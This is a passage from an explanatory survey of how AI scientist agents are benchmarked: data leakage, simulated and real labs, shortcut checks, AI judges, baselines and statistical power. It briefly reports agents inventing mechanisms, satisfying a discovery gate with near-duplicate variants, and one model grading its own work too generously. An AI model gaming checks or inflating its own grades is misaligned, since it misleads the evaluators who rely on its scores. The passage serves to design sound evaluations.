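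Real measurements don't guarantee correct conclusions either. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, became well known for making new inorganic materials, but in January 2026 its researchers published a correction that revised claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that an assay shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the agent's explanation for it. An agent can run a correct protocol, get a real measurement and explain it with an invented mechanism.

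Some designers combine a real laboratory with a simulated copy, called a digital twin. In AISLE, a model can try many recipes in the twin and send only the promising ones to the machines, whose results then help correct the twin. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a twin called VERID, which tracks what has happened in the physical laboratory across runs. Its developers first test agents on cheap experiments with dyes instead of expensive biochemical reagents. However, an agent that handles dyes well may still have trouble with enzymes, which can lose their activity while the agent is working.

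### Real and invented science

A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark on a static benchmark, but in a feedback loop its recall can also look like skilled search, as with the perovskite data that Akke and colleagues dropped. An agent with web access can also find the original paper during the run. Wen and Liu allow web searches but block the known sources of their answers. They acknowledge that the block could fail and that a model may have memorised the published data in training.

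One precaution is to ask the model for the answer before it runs any experiment, as *TwinLab-Bench* does with closed-book probes. A correct answer is a clear warning that the model may already know the result. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model may fail to recall a result when asked directly but recognise it partway through a run, as Claude Opus 5 did with mathematical test functions.

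Unpublished records give better protection. Reilly and colleagues built LabBench from laboratory archives that a model is unlikely to have seen online. However, outsiders have more difficulty checking the answer key when the records are private, and publishing the records would end the protection.

Designers can also invent the science, as DiscoverPhysics does with its forces. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests a system called Albert in virtual worlds. Each world has three to six mock instruments, and Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory. ARIA stresses that these are "virtual worlds, not real wet labs".

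An invented world tests whether an agent can learn from data, but it prevents the agent from using much of the knowledge a scientist would normally rely on. Invented chemistry would hide the strength that language models showed on reactions with named ingredients. It might also reward agents that are good at guessing the kind of rule designers like to invent. To find out whether success transfers, an evaluator could run the same agents in invented and real settings and compare the rankings.

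SlowLab's greenhouses follow a published simulator of real crops, so general knowledge of horticulture is useful. But every site has its own crop variety and building, with properties the agent can't see, so no textbook contains the best settings for any given site. Ding and Feng also keep secret the random numbers that generate the test sites.

### Experiments that take half a year

Most simulated laboratories return a result immediately, and a bad experiment uses one unit of the budget. In SlowLab, an agent runs four greenhouse compartments for one simulated year. For each crop it fixes six settings: the day and night temperatures, the carbon dioxide level, the hours of extra light and two rules for opening the vents. The crop then occupies its compartment for 180 days unless the agent stops it early and loses the whole crop. The agent learns a crop's profit only at the end. A year allows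 two full crops per compartment, or eight experiments in total.

At the end of the year the agent recommends one group of settings. The evaluator simulates crops planted on 1 January and 2 July in three weather years that the agent hasn't seen, and averages the six profits:

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₆) / 6

Here each m is a crop's revenue minus its costs, in euros per square metre. Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 sites, along with a form of Bayesian optimisation as the baseline. They also scored a standard grower's setting, which needs no experiments. These are the average scores:

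| Method | Starting recommendation | After a year, with all readings | After a year, with final totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian baseline | 29.34 (the grower's setting) | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |

With all readings, the models ended 3.99 to 5.60 euros below the baseline. The comparison isn't equal, because the baseline starts from the grower's setting and the models have to choose their own. Ding and Feng had also tuned the baseline's statistical model on 788 simulated crops from other sites.

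The starting recommendations show how much this mattered. DeepSeek was already 3.98 euros behind before the first experiment, which accounts for most of its final gap of 5.60. GLM started only 0.99 behind but fell another 3.00 behind during the year, when the baseline improved by 4.28 and GLM by 1.27. This split between starting and later losses is rough, because a method that starts lower can find improvements more easily.

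Ding and Feng first planned to use ordinary Bayesian optimisation, without the grower's setting. On eight pilot sites it scored 7.30 euros below that setting, so they replaced it. On the 48 test sites, the language models ended between 1.32 euros below the grower's setting and 0.28 euros above it. The pilot and test sites differ, but the models would probably have beaten the original baseline. The result therefore shows that these models fall well short of an optimiser with good prior information, but not that they search worse than one without it. The obvious next test would be to give the models the grower's setting too.

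The size of the gap also depends on the simulated building. Ding and Feng reran 16 sites with more heat passing through the side walls than their normal range allows. On those sites, DeepSeek's deficit shrank from 5.23 to 2.19 euros and GLM's from 4.31 to 0.90 euros. MiMo went from a deficit of 3.04 euros to a lead of 0.30 euros.

### Gathering evidence and reading it

While a crop grows, sensors record the climate, the canopy and the harvest so far. To measure how much these readings helped, Ding and Feng had each language model plan its first planting and then continued the campaign twice from that point, once with access to every reading and once with only the totals for each finished crop. Access to the readings lowered the final score by 0.30 to 0.76 euros, depending on the method, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

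The language models rarely planted at a time when the mid-season readings could help. In 94–100% of the campaigns with full access, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, when they already had the final totals. They could have left some compartments empty at the start and filled them mid-season, using the readings so far. The baseline did this and also gained nothing, so the readings may add little useful information beyond the final totals in this task.

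A poor recommendation can come from uninformative experiments or from misreading good ones. To separate these causes, Ding and Feng changed which method interpreted the evidence. They gave the complete evidence from 64 finished campaigns, 16 for each method, to each language model and to the final step of the baseline, which fits a Gaussian process and picks the best setting already tried. If a model had collected good evidence and misread it, another method should have made a much better recommendation from the same evidence.

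None did. When language models read the files, their recommendations scored 0.40 to 0.64 euros lower on average than the originals. The baseline's reader scored 0.85 euros higher, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. It returned its own original answer on the 16 baseline files, so the gain came from the other 48, where the gain averaged about 1.1 euros if each file counts equally. That is much less than the gap of 4 to 5.6 euros between the models and the baseline.

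Ding and Feng conclude that the models fell behind mainly because of where they started and what they tried. The test supports this, but the baseline's reader can only choose among settings that the campaign tried. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a reader could do by working out a better setting that nobody had planted.

### Strategies that should pass and shortcuts that should fail

An agent may score low because the task is impossible, or high because the task has a shortcut. Wen and Liu used simple programs to check for both problems. In each of their campaigns, an agent has to pass a discovery gate, by measuring enough good candidates, and a learning gate, by submitting a program that ranks candidates it couldn't measure, with the best near the top.

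The ranking score, NDCG, divides each candidate's value by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. Suppose three candidates have values of 3, 1 and 0. The perfect order gives 3/1 + 1/1.585 = 3.63. Swapping the top two gives 1/1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89, so the score is 2.89 / 3.63 ≈ 0.80.

Wen and Liu set the pass marks with the help of several kinds of program:

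- A reference strategy uses only what an agent would have, for example by testing widely at first and then concentrating on the best region. It must pass both gates with at least 10% to spare.
- Fixed strategies choose their experiments without looking at the results. They must fail at least 90% of the time when Wen and Liu divide the data differently.
- Predictors that run no experiments rank the unseen candidates from simple rules or from the free starting data. They must fail the learning gate just as often.
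- An agent that does nothing must score zero.

These checks exposed several shortcuts. The goal of one campaign is to find variants of a protein that detect lead in water but do not respond to zinc. The original researchers had used a model to choose the variants for their later rounds, so the list revealed part of the answer. Ranking those variants by the number of changes at six positions scored 0.729 without any measurements. After Wen and Liu removed the later rounds, their five predictors that used no experiments scored below 0.03.

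In a campaign on magnetic alloys, the scientific literature points to one promising mixture of cobalt and nickel. An agent that orders the 64 alloys closest to that mixture finds 39 of the best 60. But the data contain two peaks, so Wen and Liu base half of the discovery score on whichever peak the agent has covered less well. An agent that finds only the peak known from the literature scores at most 0.25, below the 0.60 it needs to pass.

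Near-copies are another shortcut. In one enzyme run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required. But many were almost identical, and the full set covered only 142 of the 175 distinct families the gate also requires.

The checks leave some gaps. In a campaign on catalysts for producing oxygen, the reference strategy breaks ties by position in the candidate list, so it passes with only 6 of the 12 list orders Wen and Liu used. In the lead campaign, a strategy that ignores its results passes both gates on 2 of 30 divisions of the data. The predictors that run no experiments are simple rules and small statistical models, so their failure doesn't show how much a language model remembers. Asking each tested model for a ranking before its first experiment would help measure that.

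Ten combinations of model and software made three attempts at each campaign, and 51 of the 180 attempts passed. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate and 66 missed both. A combined pass rate would not show these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 failed the lead campaign all three times because it found too few good variants, although its rankings of unseen variants passed each time. In the propylene campaign, 19 of the 24 failed attempts found enough good alloys but ranked alloys poorly.

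### Exact scores and AI judges

Wen and Liu can score every run exactly. Their software logs every experiment in a record that the agent can't edit, and it runs the submitted program twice without network access, rejecting it if the outputs differ. Two evaluators will therefore get the same score from the same run. But the ranking score doesn't measure whether the agent understood why one alloy works better than another. Exact rules can also be too rigid, as when PhysGym rejected an equation that was correct to five significant figures.

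Language models now grade most written explanations because experts are slow and expensive. The models' scores depend on the grading instructions, as EurekaBench's two sets of rules showed. The scores may also be too generous when a model grades its own work, as GPT-6 Astra did in Into the Unknown.

Errors by a judge don't simply cancel out. If p is the true share of correct explanations, a is the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one, and r is the chance that it rejects a correct one, then

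observed share = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose both error rates are 10%. An agent that is right 5% of the time appears to be right 14% of the time, and one that is right 20% of the time appears to be right 26% of the time. The better agent is four times as successful but appears less than twice as successful. On hard tasks most explanations are wrong, so false acceptances can make up most of the score even when their rate is low.

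If experts mark a random sample of the same explanations, the evaluator can estimate a and r and correct the result:

p = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − r)

For the weaker agent, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every agent. An agent that writes wrong explanations fluently may get more false acceptances than one that writes them clumsily, so the experts need to sample each agent's work separately.

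Narrow questions, such as LabBench's yes-or-no criteria, leave a judge less room for interpretation than a request for an overall mark. But with such questions, a correct answer the designer didn't expect may lose marks, as probably happened to Qwen3.5 in DiscoverPhysics.

### Baselines, tools and money

An ordinary programming error can make a baseline wrong. In the first run of SlowLab, the software passed the six greenhouse settings to the baseline in alphabetical order, but the baseline's statistical model expected a different order. After Ding and Feng corrected this, the baseline's average rose from 31.10 to 33.62 euros, and GLM's deficit against it grew from 1.43 euros, which wasn't significant, to 3.99. The language models' results barely changed. Because Ding and Feng published both sets of results, readers can see how much the conclusion depended on the quality of the baseline.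 The fixed grower's setting gave them a second point of comparison that the error couldn't affect.

Tools raise a similar problem. Every method in SlowLab has the same analysis tools, but a method may not use them much. Before their second planting, the language models called the program that predicts a growing crop's profit between 0.9 and 3.6 times on average. In Autonomous Science Bench, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta run in their makers' own coding software, while the open models run in a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent. Wen and Liu acknowledge that their scores measure each model together with its software. Such scores are useful to someone choosing a product, but they can't show which language model is better. Running every model in the same software would be fairer in one sense, although it might suit some models and handicap others, as Corral's two scaffolds did with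 GPT-OSS.

Agents that run the same number of experiments can differ widely in cost and time. In Autonomous Science Bench, GPT-6 Astra cost $190.22 for 18 attempts and passed 13 of them, or $14.63 per success. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6.91 and passed five, or $1.38 per success. Astra's extra cost may be trivial when each experiment uses expensive materials, but if the oracle is a free lookup table, a user might prefer to run Luna ten times, provided they can recognise the successful run. On LabBench, Astra and Opus 5.5 had almost the same score, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

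The price of real experiments also limits how many agents an evaluator can test. Wen and Liu plan to connect their benchmark to physical laboratories and give most of the laboratory time to agents that have done well so far. Each agent's results on recorded data would serve as the starting point. They haven't tested this plan. It would save experiments, but an agent that does badly on recorded data and well in a real laboratory might get too few measurements to show it. They intend to reduce this risk by giving the recorded-data results little weight.

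### How small a difference a study can detect

Before running SlowLab, Ding and Feng decided that a difference below 2 euros per square metre would be too small to matter in practice. Whether 48 sites are enough to detect a difference of that size depends on how much the results vary. For each site, they subtract one method's score from the other's. If SD is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of sites, then approximately

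smallest detectable difference = (z₁ + z₂) × SD / √n

z₁ depends on how strict the test is. Ding and Feng ran seven main tests, and to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the strictest one uses a threshold of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, which gives z₁ = 2.69. z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For the usual power of 80%, z₂ = 0.84. If the differences between sites have a standard deviation of 4 euros, the smallest detectable difference is 3.53 × 4 / √48 ≈ 2.0 euros.

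Ding and Feng report values from 1.30 to 3.03 euros, depending on the test. At 1.30, the study would very probably detect a difference of 2 euros. At 3.03, the chance is only 36% by the same formula. The number of sites needed grows with the square of the improvement, so reducing 3.03 to 2 would take 48 × (3.03 / 2)² ≈ 110 sites.

A result that isn't significant can therefore mean that a study was too small. The confidence interval helps to distinguish this from a real absence of effect. For the sensor readings, no method's 95% interval extended above a gain of 0.49 euros, so the data are good evidence against a benefit of 2 euros under these conditions. The gaps between the language models and the baseline were large enough to detect easily.

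Scoring each recommendation in only three weather years gives a standard error of about 0.76 euros for the difference at one site. Averaging over 48 sites reduces this to 0.76 / √48 ≈ 0.11 euros. Simulating more weather years would therefore improve the precision very little, while adding sites would improve it a lot.

Autonomous Science Bench is at the other extreme, with six campaigns and three attempts per campaign. Astra passed 13 of 18 attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 12. Even if all 18 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for Astra's 72% would run from about 49% to 88%. Attempts at the same campaign aren't independent samples of scientific work, since three successes on one enzyme are little evidence of how an agent would do on alloys. Estimating how an agent would do on other campaigns requires adding campaigns, because more attempts at these six would only show how reliable it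 is on them.

SlowLab could include 48 sites because its simulator took little compute and all its language-model calls cost only $18.70. A real greenhouse would need a year for each campaign, and AISLE's organisers had to choose chemistry that took minutes. The most realistic oracles therefore tend to produce the least precise scores, because they allow fewer runs.

### Choices, gains and risks

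| Choice | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real outcomes at almost no cost | No result for untested ideas; the choice of past experiments may reveal the answer |
| Fitted model | Outcomes for candidates that nobody measured | Agents may find the model's errors and get credit for them |
| Language model acting as the laboratory | Agents can design their own experiments | Invented or inconsistent readings |
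| Simulator | Exact truth and cheap repetition | Rankings may depend on unrealistic assumptions |
| Real laboratory | Real noise, faults and materials | High cost, few runs, and scores that depend on the equipment |
| Published science | Domain knowledge counts, as it does in research | The model may remember or look up the answer |
| Private records | Little chance of recall | Outsiders can't easily check the answer key |
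| Invented science | Agents have to learn from the experiments | Success may not transfer to real subjects |
| Slow, irreversible experiments | Tests planning and scheduling | Few experiments per run; early choices dominate |
| Reference strategies and shortcut checks | Evidence that a task is possible and requires experiments | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
| Exact scoring | The same run always gets the same score | May miss understanding or reject an equivalent answer |
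| AI judge | Can assess written explanations cheaply | False credit, sensitivity to instructions and bias towards similar work |
| Baseline with expert knowledge | A demanding and practical standard | Confuses better starting information with better search |
| Each maker's own software | Shows what users of the product would get | Can't separate the model from its tools |
| More tasks | Better evidence about new tasks | Higher design cost |
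| More attempts per task | Better evidence about reliability | Says little about other tasks |
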